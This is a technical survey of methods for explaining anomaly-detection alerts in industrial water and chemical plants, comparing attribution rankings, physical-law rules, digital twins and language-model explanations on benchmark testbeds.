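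The order reversed on the attacks. The researchers ranked the components when each detector first crossed its threshold. Ranked by raw error, the manipulated component came first in 39% of the cases the CNN detected, 30% for the GRU and 24% for the LSTM. It was missing from the top ten in 32%, 28% and 34% of cases, respectively. The statistical detectors did worse, ranking the manipulated component first in 8% of cases for AR and 18% for PASAD. Both model each reading separately, so components that are only responding to a manipulation also look abnormal.

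SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps did worse than raw error for all three networks. The researchers compared methods by average rank, which is the manipulated component's place in the list divided by the number of components. Lower is better, and a random order would average about 0.5. For the CNN, raw error averaged 0.187, SHAP 0.224, LEMNA 0.246 and saliency maps 0.257. On a plant with 51 components, LEMNA's average would put the manipulated component in about 13th place.

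These percentages leave out the manipulations that the detectors missed. The CNN detected 103 of the 156, and for 70 of those the right component was in the top ten. An operator shown the top ten would therefore have been shown the right component for 45% of all manipulations.

The figures also exclude false alerts. A ranking always puts some component first, even when nothing is wrong, as was the case for nearly all of the tank's alerts. The ranking may still lead operators to the condition that triggered the alert, but it does not show them that the condition is harmless.

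### Why timing matters

In SWaT attack 10 (number 19 in the dataset's own list), researchers at the testbed set the reading of the chemical sensor AIT504 to a false value of 16. The error on that reading alone was too small to trigger an alert from the GRU. But the false value caused the reverse-osmosis stage, which filters the water through a membrane, to begin shutting down. Other readings then moved away from their predicted values, and the total error crossed the threshold more than 100 seconds after the attack began. By that time, many healthy components also looked abnormal.

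In their presentation, Fung and colleagues compare three windows of data for an attribution method to use on this attack. A window that ends when the attack starts contains mostly normal data, so it shows little of the manipulation. A window that ends at detection is available in practice, but it includes the attack's consequences as well as the false reading. A window that begins when the attack starts is the best choice because it contains the false reading and fewer of its later effects, but nobody knows the start time while the attack is under way.

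The CNN's average ranks show how much this matters:

| Time from start of manipulation to detection | Cases | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 steps | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 steps | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 steps or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| All cases, ranked at detection | 103 | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
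| All cases, window aligned to the start | 103 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.112 |

Aligning the window to the start of the manipulation improves LEMNA's average rank from 0.246 to 0.112, or from about 13th place to sixth among 51 components. LEMNA also becomes the best method for all three networks. Ranking by raw error improves little for the CNN and gets slightly worse for the other two.

Early detection accounts for most of LEMNA's poor average, although Attack 10 is an example of late detection. When the CNN raised an alert within 50 steps, the window still held some data from before the manipulation, and LEMNA's average rank was 0.388, compared with 0.096 for detections after 100 steps. Saliency maps and SHAP, by contrast, did worse when detection was late. The first three rows contain different attacks, and the second has only ten, so differences between them may partly reflect how hard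 each attack was to attribute. The last two rows compare the same 103 cases.

Operators should not have to wait for a better ranking before they receive an alert. The system can send the alert at once and update the ranking as more data arrive.

Attribution can help even when there was no alert. For manipulations that the CNN missed, LEMNA's average rank with an aligned window was 0.106, about the same as for those the CNN caught, while the average for raw error was 0.334. An engineer who learns of a problem from another source and knows roughly when it started could therefore use LEMNA on stored data to look for its origin.

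### Components and attacks that are hard to rank

Actuators with discrete states, such as a valve that is either open or closed, are the hardest components to identify. With aligned windows and the CNN, LEMNA's average rank was 0.085 for manipulated sensors, 0.034 for actuators with a continuous range, and 0.291 for discrete actuators. Raw error did poorly on both kinds of actuator, at 0.306 and 0.330. Fung and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods fail on discrete states because they treat them as continuous numbers. A gradient, for example, describes the effect of a very small change in a pump's state, which has no physical meaning if the pump can only be on or off.

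With every method, small manipulations were harder to attribute than large ones. Attacks on several components at once raised LEMNA's average rank for the CNN from 0.070 to 0.252.

Slow changes caused even more trouble. In the simulated chemical plant, the researchers compared a sensor that jumps to a false value with one that drifts steadily to the same value. The CNN took an average of 200 seconds to detect the jumps and 1,232 seconds to detect the drifts. LEMNA's average rank worsened from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than a random order, while the average rank for raw error worsened only from 0.075 to 0.147. The comparison covers just five sensors, but instruments often fail by drifting, so an owner should test LEMNA on drifts before relying on it.

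Because the methods fail in different circumstances, Fung and colleagues combined three of them by scaling the scores from raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA to a common range and adding them up. For actuators, where raw error is weak, they gave the other two scores 2.5 times the weight. The combination did better than each method alone at most moments, and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after detection. By their rough figures for the LSTM on SWaT, the manipulated component was missing from the top ten in about 40% of cases with raw error and about 20% with the best combination. They chose the weight and the delay using the same attacks they report results on, so the gain could be smaller at another plant.

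### Methods published since

Attacks on several components are the target of Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*. Like LIME, their method fits a simple formula to the detector's output on altered copies of the input. The formula is a factorization machine, which includes a term for every pair of readings:

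*ŷ* = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ ⟨**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ⟩ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Here *b* is a constant, *w*ᵢ is the separate effect of reading *i*, and the second sum runs over all pairs of readings. Each reading has a vector **v**ᵢ of ten numbers, and the product of two vectors gives the strength of the pair's joint effect. With 51 readings there are 1,275 pairs, but the vectors require only 510 values. The pair terms let the formula represent a case like the tank, where an inflow of 2.5 and a steady level are each normal but not together. A component's final score combines its separate effect with its pair effects.

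On SWaT attacks that involved several components, the method had an average rank of 0.154, against 0.189 for SHAP and 0.201 for LEMNA (lower is better). It ranked a manipulated component first in 25% of cases, against 10% for the other two. The detector had caught only eight such attacks, so a handful of components account for the difference. Across all SWaT attacks, SHAP did better, with an average rank of 0.291 against 0.338 for the best factorization machine. On single-component attacks in WADI, SHAP ranked the right component first in 71% of cases and the best factorization machine did so in 56%. An owner could add the method for attacks on several components, but these results do not support replacing SHAP or LEMNA with it.

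Standard SHAP scores each reading at each moment separately, and software then adds up the scores for each sensor. ShaTS, a method by Franco de la Peña and colleagues, groups all of a sensor's readings in the window before calculating any scores, so the readings are included or left out together. It can also group readings by moment or by process stage. Grouping by sensor reduces the computation because the number of groups doesn't grow with the length of the window. In the SWaT data they used, 44 components have values that vary, so there are always 44 groups. An exact calculation would still need 2⁴³ sets for each component, about 9 trillion, so ShaTS samples 880. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, it took less than a second per window in most settings.

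By the researchers' count, ShaTS ranked an attacked component first in 14 of 21 detected SWaT attacks, compared with 6 for standard SHAP. It identified the right process stage in 19 of the 21, compared with 8 for standard SHAP. In the attack on AIT504, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total score, while standard SHAP gave it 17.8%.

ShaTS had an easier task than the methods in Fung and colleagues' test. Its detector was a classifier trained on labelled attacks, and the data split could put parts of one attack in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could learn which sensor indicated a particular attack. The researchers also averaged the scores over each whole attack, which an operator cannot do when the alert arrives. The comparison with standard SHAP is still informative because both methods explained the same classifier with the same background sample. But an owner whose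 detector was trained only on normal data should not expect to find the right component two times in three.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) addresses the baseline problem. It points out that replacing one sensor's readings with values from any normal period can create combinations that the plant never produces. The detector then gives a high score to an impossible state, and the attribution reflects this. The paper's method instead takes replacement values from recorded normal periods in which all the other readings resemble the current ones. The paper shows that the two approaches can differ most when a sensor's normal values depend strongly on the rest of the plant, as a tank level's rate of change does.

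In the tank, the level rises during normal periods with an inflow of 2.5 and an outflow of 2.0, so substituting a rising level removes the error. In normal periods with a steady level and an outflow of 2.0, the inflow is 2.0, so substituting that inflow also removes the error. So does raising the outflow to 2.5. All three instruments therefore get about the same score, which is right because the readings alone cannot show which instrument is wrong. Ranking by raw error hides this uncertainty by putting the level far ahead.

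Mishra and colleagues report that their method identified root causes more accurately than existing methods on two datasets, SWaT and MSDS, with several detectors. The method depends on finding comparable normal periods. In an unusual operating state, even the closest normal period may not be very similar, so the system should report how similar it is.

### Whether attention shows causes

Some detectors produce a graph as part of their normal operation, so they need no separate attribution method. Koistinen and colleagues built one that predicts each component's value from a weighted mix of the other components' recent behaviour. It calculates a set of these weights, called attention, for each component. When the detector raises an alert, the display shows the components with the largest prediction errors and draws the strongest attention weights as arrows between them.

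The method detected 20 attacks in the 2015 SWaT data. In 15 of them, at least one alert had a manipulated component among the three with the largest errors. In 12, the arrows between components at least partly matched known causal relationships. The researchers, who describe themselves as non-experts in water treatment, checked the arrows against plant documentation and published maps of cause and effect. A partial match could mean that an arrow joined the right components but pointed the wrong way.

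A high attention weight means one component's behaviour helped to predict another's. Two pumps that start on the same command predict each other well, although neither affects the other. Such false links appeared between pumps and valves in distant parts of SWaT. They disappeared when the researchers specified in the model which components shared a stage and which stages were connected. However, the researchers warn that this can also remove links that reflect real long-distance effects, such as a false pressure reading in the filtration stage that disturbs a flow meter in the final stage.

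The arrows were least helpful when a fault spread. The researchers note that their detector often misses the true source when one failure causes others. In one attack, closing a pump stopped the flow into a tank downstream. The first alerts came 37 minutes later and listed flow and pressure sensors but not the pump, so an operator who followed the arrows would have been looking at the effects of the attack rather than its source.

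Operators can therefore use attention to choose which other instruments to examine, but it does not establish what caused what. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* has "explaining causalities" in its subtitle, but its arrows do not prove causation. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) instead aims to start from the plant's known dependencies and trace how a disturbance spreads through the process. It uses a SWaT case in which a false level reading leads to an overflow.

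### What to compute at the alert and what to recompute later

When an alert is raised, the system should rank components by raw prediction error. The detector has already calculated this error, and in Fung and colleagues' test, ranking by it at the time of the alert outperformed the more elaborate methods with all three neural networks. The list should contain about ten components, because the right one was first in only 24% to 39% of cases but in the top ten in 66% to 72%. The process stage is also worth showing, because ShaTS identified it more often than the component. On/off actuators need a separate display of their current states and recent commands, because no method ranks them reliably.

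Soon afterwards, the system can replace the list with one that combines raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA. The best delay in the test was 25 to 50 seconds, for detectors whose windows held 50 readings. An owner should not simply convert this delay into a number of readings, because the tank's detector takes only one a minute, and waiting for another 25 to 50 would use up most of the hour before the tank overflows. The detector has already waited 12 minutes before raising the alert, so the system can calculate the combined ranking immediately from the readings taken in that time.

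After an alert, an engineer can use the data historian to find the first reading that departed from its prediction, even slightly, and recompute LEMNA and saliency maps with a window that starts there. Because the time of the alert is a poor guide to when the anomaly began, as attack 10 shows, it makes sense to try several start times and see whether the same components stay near the top of the ranking. Methods that use random sampling also need several runs, because a component that comes first in only one run may have ranked there by chance.

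For SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual replacement, the baseline should come from normal periods with similar operating conditions. The system should store the baseline with the scores so that others can repeat the calculation. If the engineer suspects slow drift, raw error over a long period is a better guide than LEMNA. If several components have nearly equal scores, as in the tank, the operator should begin with whichever is quickest to check.

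## Explaining an alert from process rules and physical laws

Some detectors need no ranking step because they test named relations between readings, and the alert shows which relation has failed. A relation that must hold whenever the plant is working normally is called a process invariant. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) gives the example of the link between a tank's level and its inflow and outflow. For the tank alert, the message would be that the level has not risen as the two flows require, which an operator can check with a calculator.

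### The mass balance of a tank

Water barely compresses, so the volume in a tank changes only by what flows in and out. If the tank has vertical sides and a cross-section *A*, its volume is *A* times the level *L*, and therefore:

*A* × d*L*/d*t* = *Q*in − *Q*out

Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, turn this equation into a test on recorded data. Over an interval Δ*t* in which the flows stay roughly constant, the level should change by (*Q*in − *Q*out) × Δ*t* / *A*. The residual is the difference between the change on the display and the change that the flows require:

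*r* = Δ*L* − (*Q*in − *Q*out) × Δ*t* / *A*

Based on the flows, the tank's level should rise by 6.7 cm in 12 minutes. The display shows no rise, so the residual (displayed change minus expected change) is −6.7 cm.

Because of instrument error, the residual is rarely zero even in a healthy plant, so the rule needs a tolerance. Suppose each flow meter is accurate to within 0.05 cubic metres an hour and each level reading to within 2 mm. The level change is the difference between two readings, so its error can reach 4 mm. In the worst case, the flow errors add another 0.1 × Δ*t* / *A*, which is 1.1 mm for every minute of the interval.

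| Interval | Rise the flows require | Tolerance | Residual divided by tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.5 mm | 4.1 mm | 0.1 |
| 1 minute | 5.6 mm | 5.1 mm | 1.1 |
| 12 minutes | 66.7 mm | 17.3 mm | 3.8 |
| 60 minutes | 333 mm | 71 mm | 4.7 |

A longer interval makes the test more sensitive because the level errors enter only at its two ends. But the flow errors grow in proportion to the expected rise, so the last column stays below 5 however long the operator waits. The interval therefore matters as much as the tolerance. Nijsse and colleagues use 5-second steps, which suit the sudden manipulations in their data but are too short to reveal this tank's stuck level.

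The tolerance also sets the smallest leak that the rule can reliably detect. Over 12 minutes, a 17.3 mm change in level is 26 litres, so a leak of up to 0.13 cubic metres an hour, or about 3 cubic metres a day, could go unnoticed even with perfect meters.

Owners can set the tolerance from recorded data instead of data sheets. Nijsse and colleagues take the 99.9th percentile of the absolute residual on clean data and multiply it by 1.5. This allows for turbulence and other noise that data sheets leave out. The data must be clean because a meter that was already faulty during the recording would widen the tolerance.

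### What a broken balance leaves open

The residual cannot single out one of the four possible causes of the tank alert, but it does show how large each error would have to be:

| Possible cause | What would restore the balance | Water in the tank now |
|---|---|---|
| False level reading | A true level 6.7 cm above the display | 0.87 m, rising |
| Inflow meter reads high | A true inflow of 2.0, not 2.5 | 0.80 m, steady |
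| Outflow meter reads low | A true outflow of 2.5, not 2.0 | 0.80 m, steady |
| Leak | 0.5 cubic metres an hour escaping unmetered | 0.80 m, steady |

An attribution score has no such units. An operator who reads that the level contributed 7.7 to a score of 8.7 cannot tell what value would have been normal, but someone can test the claim that the true outflow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour. If the outlet pump can deliver only 2.2, for example, an error in the outflow meter's reading cannot be the whole explanation.

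Other rules can shorten the list. If the outflow runs into a second tank with its own level sensor, an outflow meter that reads low would break the balance of both tanks, so the meter is probably right if the second balance holds. A working level sensor also usually flickers by a millimetre or so as the surface moves, so a signal that stays identical to the last digit for 12 minutes has probably frozen. This noise check is useless if the historian rounds levels to the nearest centimetre.

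### Contribution plots and smearing

Process engineers have used a kind of attribution with statistical alarms since the early 1990s. In statistical process monitoring, software compares current readings with a model of normal operation, often one built by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few patterns across the readings that account for most of the variation in normal data. The software reconstructs each new set of readings from those patterns and raises an alarm if the sum of the squared errors is too large. A contribution plot is a bar chart of each reading's share of that sum. *Fault Identification in Batch Processes Using Process Data or Contribution Plots*, by Wuyts, Gins and colleagues, reports that operators and experts commonly use these plots to look for root causes.

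The plots suffer from smearing, in which a fault in one reading inflates the bars of healthy ones. PCA rebuilds each reading from a mix of all of them, so a false value also distorts the rebuilt values of readings that normally move with it. The tank is an extreme case because only one relation, the mass balance, links its three readings. Suppose PCA gives the relation weights of 0.80 for inflow, 0.50 for outflow and 0.33 for the change in level, ignoring signs. Each bar is the square of its weight times the same squared residual. Whichever instrument has failed, the inflow gets 64% of the total, the outflow 25% and the level 11%, so the inflow bar is the largest even when the level sensor is stuck.

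Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, used a three-variable case of this kind to prove that the traditional plot can point to the wrong sensor no matter how large the fault is. Their alternative scores each reading by how far the alarm index would fall if that reading were replaced with the best-fitting value. When one sensor has a very large fault, no other sensor scores higher. In the tank example, however, all three readings would tie, as they do under Mishra and colleagues' method. In a simulation with six readings and one faulty sensor at a time, the new scores identified the right sensor in 91% of the cases that the squared error detected, compared with 78% for the traditional scores.

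Two faulty sensors are much harder to identify than one. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, found that neither the traditional scores nor the reconstruction-based ones guarantee a correct answer in that case. In their simulation, the traditional plot of the squared error was right at most 7% of the time, and picking the readings furthest from their normal averages did better. They also showed that the bars depend on how many PCA patterns the engineer chose to keep. They advise using contributions only if the patterns have a sound physical interpretation, as a mass balance does from the start.

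### Rules that engineers write

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a hacking contest on a water treatment testbed. The defenders placed their rules inside the plant's own controllers, which checked them in every control cycle. Some rules applied only in a given state. In SWaT, for example, the inflow must exceed a minimum when the inlet valve is open. Other rules, like the mass balance, applied at all times.

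Writing such rules for a whole plant takes a lot of work, and experts get some of them wrong. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 rules that specialists had published for SWaT, then discarded 14 as duplicates and 16 because they raised too many false alerts. The remaining 33 detected 53% of the attacks with three false alerts. The paper also reports that a group of experts from Singapore's water agency tried for months to derive a full model of SWaT and failed.

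### Rules mined from data

Software can search for the rules instead. A method by Feng and colleagues, described in *SoK* (2023), looks for statements that hold throughout a long record of normal operation, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the level is below its maximum". However, a statement may have held during the recording only by chance. In Wolsing and colleagues' tests, the method detected 86% of the SWaT attacks but raised 182 false alerts. On BATADAL, a simulated city water network, it detected every attack but raised 865 false alerts.

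Wolsing and colleagues built a more selective system, GeCo, which fits one short equation to each reading. For the level of SWaT's first tank, in millimetres, it found:

next level = level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

The readings are one second apart and the flows are in cubic metres an hour, so this is the mass balance again. The two coefficients imply a tank cross-section of about 1.4 square metres, which an engineer can compare with the drawings. The constant is tiny for each one-second step but adds up to 3 cm an hour. A constant fitted this way absorbs any meter bias or leak present during the recording, so an engineer should ask where it comes from.

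GeCo adds up evidence over time with a cumulative sum:

*C* = max(0, previous *C* + |observed − predicted| − allowance)

The allowance is the average error on normal data plus one standard deviation. If that comes to 2.8 mm a minute for the hypothetical tank, the stuck level's constant error of 5.6 mm a minute adds about 2.8 mm to *C* every minute, or 33 mm in 12 minutes. *C* keeps growing until it crosses the threshold.

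GeCo detected 86% of the attacks in SWaT with four false alerts, and all the attacks in BATADAL with no false alerts. The researchers tuned two settings separately for each dataset, which may have inflated these results. But with default settings, GeCo also detected all five attacks in a simulated chemical plant with no false alerts.

Alerts based on readable rules can still be mostly false when real events are rare. The SWaT test lasts about five days, so GeCo's four false alerts amount to nearly one a day. In a plant with one real event every 100 days, about one in 90 GeCo alerts would be true, compared with about one in 110 alerts from the expert rules.

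The rules do make alerts easier to check. Wolsing and colleagues showed GeCo's alerts to six practitioners from different industries, who explained 17 of 18 attack cases correctly and proposed sensible tests, such as checking the real water level. They found a false alert harder: three of the six recognised it as false, and two said they could find no attack. The sample is tiny, but recognising false alerts is the task operators will face most often.

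Invariant mining also fails when the data leave out part of the plant. *INVARLLM* (2024) has a language model propose invariants and then tests them statistically. One flow balance scored 0.348, below the cut-off of 0.386. Adding the flows in other connected pipes raised its score to 0.712.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a running model of the plant that receives live readings and compares them with expected values. The term covers anything from a detailed simulation to a set of rules. *Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) compares its twin with six earlier ones, all of which include machine learning. A buyer therefore can't assume that a product sold as a digital twin will show which rule was violated.

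The researchers' own digital twin checks that tank levels change in line with inflow, that flow increases when a valve opens, that readings stay within their operating range, and that no reading changes too fast. Each rule produces a violation score. The twin compares the highest score in the last 30 time steps with a threshold, then merges alerts separated by short gaps and discards very brief ones. The researchers call this training-free because no model learns from data, but the method still needs engineers to write the rules and normal data from each plant to set the threshold.

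The researchers tested the twin on BATADAL and on HAI, a testbed that combines a boiler, a turbine and a water treatment process. They compared the twin with two learned detectors, an autoencoder and an isolation forest, which flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest.

| Dataset | Detector | Attacks detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAI | Digital twin | 57% | 20 |
| HAI | Isolation forest | 98% | 328 |
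| HAI | Autoencoder | 100% | 723 |
| BATADAL | Digital twin | 60% | 21 |
| BATADAL | Isolation forest | 100% | 127 |
| BATADAL | Autoencoder | 60% | 2 |

The paper's abstract reports four false alerts for the twin on HAI, but this is an average per file across five test files, while the figures for the other two detectors are totals. When totals are compared, the twin raised about one-sixteenth as many false alerts as the isolation forest but missed far more attacks. On BATADAL, the autoencoder detected the same share of attacks as the twin with a tenth as many false alerts. The researchers had used the HAI rules unchanged, and they acknowledge that these do not fully describe a water network.

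The twin is also slow. Its average delay was 77 time steps on HAI, a little over a minute, and 30 time steps on BATADAL, which is 30 hours because the readings are an hour apart.

Kampourakis and colleagues report that the twin detected nothing on either dataset when they removed its memory of past violations, and they conclude that persistence is essential. Persistence clearly matters, but the published formulas do not explain a result of zero, because the highest score in a window can cross the threshold only if a single moment's score has crossed it. The step that discards brief alerts may therefore be responsible, in which case the experiment shows less about memory than it seems to.

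After the rules produce a score, the language model GPT-5-mini writes an interpretation. It receives only a summary of which rules were violated, how long each violation has lasted and which parts of the process are involved. It must cite the rules by number and cannot change the alert. In an earlier system by the same three researchers, described in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), a language model helped detect incidents when the rules were inconclusive.

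In the published example, the explanation cites a mismatch between flow and tank level and another between an actuator and its effect, then suggests a possible attack on the integrity of the process. An operator can use these citations to trace the two mismatches, but can't tell from them whether the cause is an attack or a pair of faulty instruments. The researchers assessed the explanations only by reading them, and found that they had no measurable effect on detection. On BATADAL, the alert threshold is a score of 0.25, but the model writes an explanation only if the score reaches 0.60, so weaker alerts have none.

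### Correlations between readings

A looser rule requires only that readings which normally move together continue to do so. Birihanu and Lendák (2025), in *Explainable correlation-based anomaly detection for Industrial Control Systems*, divide the data into windows and calculate the correlation between every pair of readings in each window. They fit a multivariate normal distribution to these correlations and flag windows that are improbable under it. SHAP then ranks the readings by their contribution to the alert, but doesn't tell the operator which relation between readings has changed.

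On SWaT, with windows of 128 readings, the detector's reported precision is 0.96, its recall 0.78 and its F1 score 0.84. Recall normally means the share of attack windows that the detector flags. Here it nearly matches the reported area under the curve at every window size, which suggests that it is the average of two shares: attack windows classified correctly and normal windows classified correctly. If so, and if the detector classified almost every normal window correctly, it flagged only about 56% of attack windows.

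The HAI results are harder to use because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives a recall of 0.58 and an F1 score of 0.53, while the table gives 0.77 and 0.87. The table's F1 score is too high for the precision and recall listed with it, so the lower figures are more plausible. On a third dataset, from simulated internet-connected devices, precision was 0.52. Birihanu and Lendák don't report the number of false alerts per day, and they could not check the supposed root causes with the testbeds' engineers.

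Correlation also discards information that a mass balance uses. An inflow meter that reads 25% too high still rises and falls with the true flow, so its correlations with other readings do not change. A level reading stuck at exactly 0.80 m does not vary, so its correlation is undefined and the software needs a special rule for it.

### Gaps in the rules

Rules cover only the relations someone wrote or mined, and the plant's meters limit what those can be. Nijsse and colleagues counted an attack as covered if more than 1% of its data rows broke a rule. Five mined rules covered 12 of the 35 attacks in their version of SWaT, and nine covered 20. They had loosened the mining settings after the five rules missed a ten-hour attack completely, so a new plant may not see the same gain. On WADI, where consumers draw unmetered water, the software found no reliable mass balance, and seven rules covered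 3 of 14 attacks. An owner can do part of this audit before buying anything, by listing which tanks and pipes have enough meters to close a balance.

Falsified readings that agree with one another pass every rule. Suppose an intruder holds the displayed level of the tank at 0.80 m and changes the displayed inflow from 2.5 to 2.0. The residual is zero, and the tank overflows 72 minutes later. Replayed data can also pass, because genuine records obey the laws of physics. When Nijsse and colleagues cut normal records into blocks and shuffled them, at most 0.36% of the rows broke a rule, about the same as in ordinary operation. Only independent evidence can expose these attacks, so the operator's physical checks matter even when every balance holds.

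Rules also need upkeep. Mining them again can be slow. GeCo took 15 hours on a large server to learn the rules for SWaT, and 47 days for WADI, which has more than twice as many readings. A written rule is easier to repair because an engineer can change a single term, but somebody has to know that it needs changing. If a contractor fits an unmetered branch pipe that draws half a cubic metre an hour from the tank, the balance will falsely show a leak for as long as the branch is open.

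## Explanations written by language models

A residual of −6.7 cm means little to an operator who has never seen the rule behind it. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text, can turn the residual into a paragraph that names a likely cause and suggests what to check. The paragraph is easier to read than a list of scores, but it mixes measurements and guesses in the same fluent prose, and an operator who wants to verify the alert has to separate them.

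### From an alert to a paragraph

In the usual design, a separate detector raises the alert and the language model explains it. Software collects the detector's scores, recent readings from the highest-ranked components, and relevant passages from manuals, drawings and procedures. To find the passages, it typically converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and picks those closest to the query. In this approach, called retrieval-augmented generation, the language model receives the scores, readings and passages in one prompt and writes a likely cause, its significance and some suggested checks.

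For the tank alert, the result might contain these statements:

| Statement | Origin | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The level has read 0.80 m for 12 minutes | Data historian | The level sensor and the network |
| The level should have risen by 6.7 cm | Calculation from the readings | Both flow meters |
| The sensor measures the level with ultrasound | Equipment manual | The manual being up to date |
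| Condensation on the sensor is probably blocking the signal | The model's inference | General knowledge of such sensors |
| Measure the level with a tape | Plant procedure, or the model's inference | Whether the software found a procedure |

Neither the readings nor the manual contains any sign of condensation. It appears in the model's explanation because texts about ultrasonic sensors often mention it. Condensation is therefore worth checking for, but the explanation is not evidence that any has formed on this sensor.

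### Normal behaviour under each actuator state

A steadily rising tank level is normal only when the inlet valve is open. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SCDT, a system built on this idea. SCDT divides records of normal operation into windows of 30 readings and sorts them by the combined state of all the actuators at the start of each window. It then summarises each sensor's window in 13 numbers, including the minimum, maximum, spread, and slope in the first, middle and last third. Because the same actuator states can occur with several normal patterns, a clustering step groups similar windows into modes. Each mode becomes a rule that sets an allowed range for each of the 13 numbers.

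Before the system goes into service, GPT-5-mini then turns the rules into a bank of short expectations, one for each combination of a sensor, a related actuator and that actuator's state. An entry for the tank might read "With the inlet valve open, the level rises steadily." In service, a program compares each new window with the numerical rules and accepts it if it fits a mode or comes close enough. GPT-5-mini receives the verdict, the actuator states and the expectations for those states, and identifies in writing the expectation that the readings contradict most.

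If the program cannot confidently match the current actuator states to any mode, the language model instead classifies the window as normal or anomalous. Woo and colleagues do not report how often this happens or how often the model is correct. A buyer should ask about this exception, because the detection scores below may partly reflect the language model's classifications.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Best F1 score of another detector |
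|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 96.2% | 83.1% | 89.2% | 83.7% |
| WADI | 89.7% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| HAI | 90.1% | 61.8% | 73.3% | 80.3% |

These figures count windows rather than attacks. On WADI, the system missed more than half of the attack windows. Precision looks high partly because attacks fill about 12% of the SWaT test data. The SWaT results imply that SCDT flagged roughly 0.45% of normal windows, or about 13 a day if each window covers half a minute.

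The evidence on the explanations is much more limited, consisting of one worked case. In a SWaT attack, the attackers forced the inlet valve MV101 open and the first tank overflowed. The language model described the tank's level as rising and unstable, and named MV101 and the pump P101 as the main suspects. Of these, MV101 matches the attack log. No operators took part, and because Woo and colleagues picked an attack that SCDT had detected, the case doesn't show what the model writes after a false alert.

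### Adding manuals and attack catalogues

*AXIS* (Dutta, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Glasgow, gives the language model more reference material. Its system ranks components with Fung and colleagues' combination of three methods, then looks up the top component in a collection of 230 documents. Some describe SWaT's components, pipework and process stages. The others cover all 83 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of methods used against control systems. GPT-4o-mini first guesses the attacker's likely aim, and the software uses that guess to retrieve matching techniques. The model then writes a summary, possible causes, impacts and countermeasures.

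The prompt asks the language model for root causes based on the attack catalogue, which steers it towards blaming an attack even when a jammed sensor or a forgotten calibration is far more likely.

Dutta scored explanations of eight attacks from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria. AXIS averaged 5.0 out of 6, compared with 3.5 for a version with simpler retrieval. It scored lowest on the physical consequences of the attack, at 1.25 out of 2. The ranking had identified the right component in all eight attacks, so the scores only show how AXIS performs when this step, the hardest one, succeeds.

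Six people with little or no experience of control systems also rated the alerts on a five-point scale. Their confidence in understanding the problem averaged 4.5 with the AXIS explanations and 3.0 with the ranking alone, and they rated AXIS 5.0 for trustworthiness. The study did not test whether they could tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, and again no operators took part.

Another attack suggests that this would have been a hard test. The attackers manipulated two chemical sensors, AIT402 and AIT502, whose readings rose by 80% and 87%. The ranking put AIT201 first, although its reading had changed by only 0.01%. When the model was given AIT201 alone, its summary described a minor disturbance in conductivity and included a warning of possible process failure. When it was given the top three components, its summary discounted AIT201 and focused on the other two, which is a good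 reason to give the model several components rather than one. Even when it was given only the two manipulated sensors, its summary listed a malfunction or a real change in the water's chemistry as possible causes, but not deliberately falsified readings.

Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Adaptive and Explainable AI Agents for Anomaly Detection in Critical IoT Infrastructure*, use a language model in both detection and explanation, but describe no human ratings. On simulated data from a power grid and healthcare equipment, their agent was 95.4% accurate, compared with 82.1% for fixed rules, and its false-positive rate was 4.2%, compared with 14.7%. The test data amount to about 13,000 records a day, so if nearly all of them are normal, a 4.2% rate means more than 500 false flags a day.

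Sharma and Mehta gave the explanations an "interpretability index" of 87.3%, compared with 41.5% for the rules. They calculated the index from information gain, attention weights and explanatory rationales, but they give no formula. It seems odd that fixed rules, which an operator can read in full, score less than half as high as a language model. The index also does not measure whether an operator would understand an alert or act on it correctly.

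### Letting the language model choose the cause

Conventional software can sometimes diagnose the cause of an anomaly after detecting it. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) compared such software with four small language models on 260 simulated incidents. Each incident was caused by a real change in the process, an instrument fault, or corruption of the data on its way from the instrument. The conventional detectors chose the right cause in 90% of incidents. The language models did so in 47% to 59% when given the detectors' evidence but not their verdict, and in 5% to 41% when given only the readings. Two of the models attributed almost every incident to an instrument fault.

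Newer and larger models do better, but they can still be less accurate than a diagnostic tool even when they see its output. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 runs of the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, each either normal or with one of five faults. On average, the models diagnosed 64.7% of runs correctly, rising to 77.4% when they also saw the diagnosis of a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled runs. The classifier alone diagnosed 83.3% correctly.

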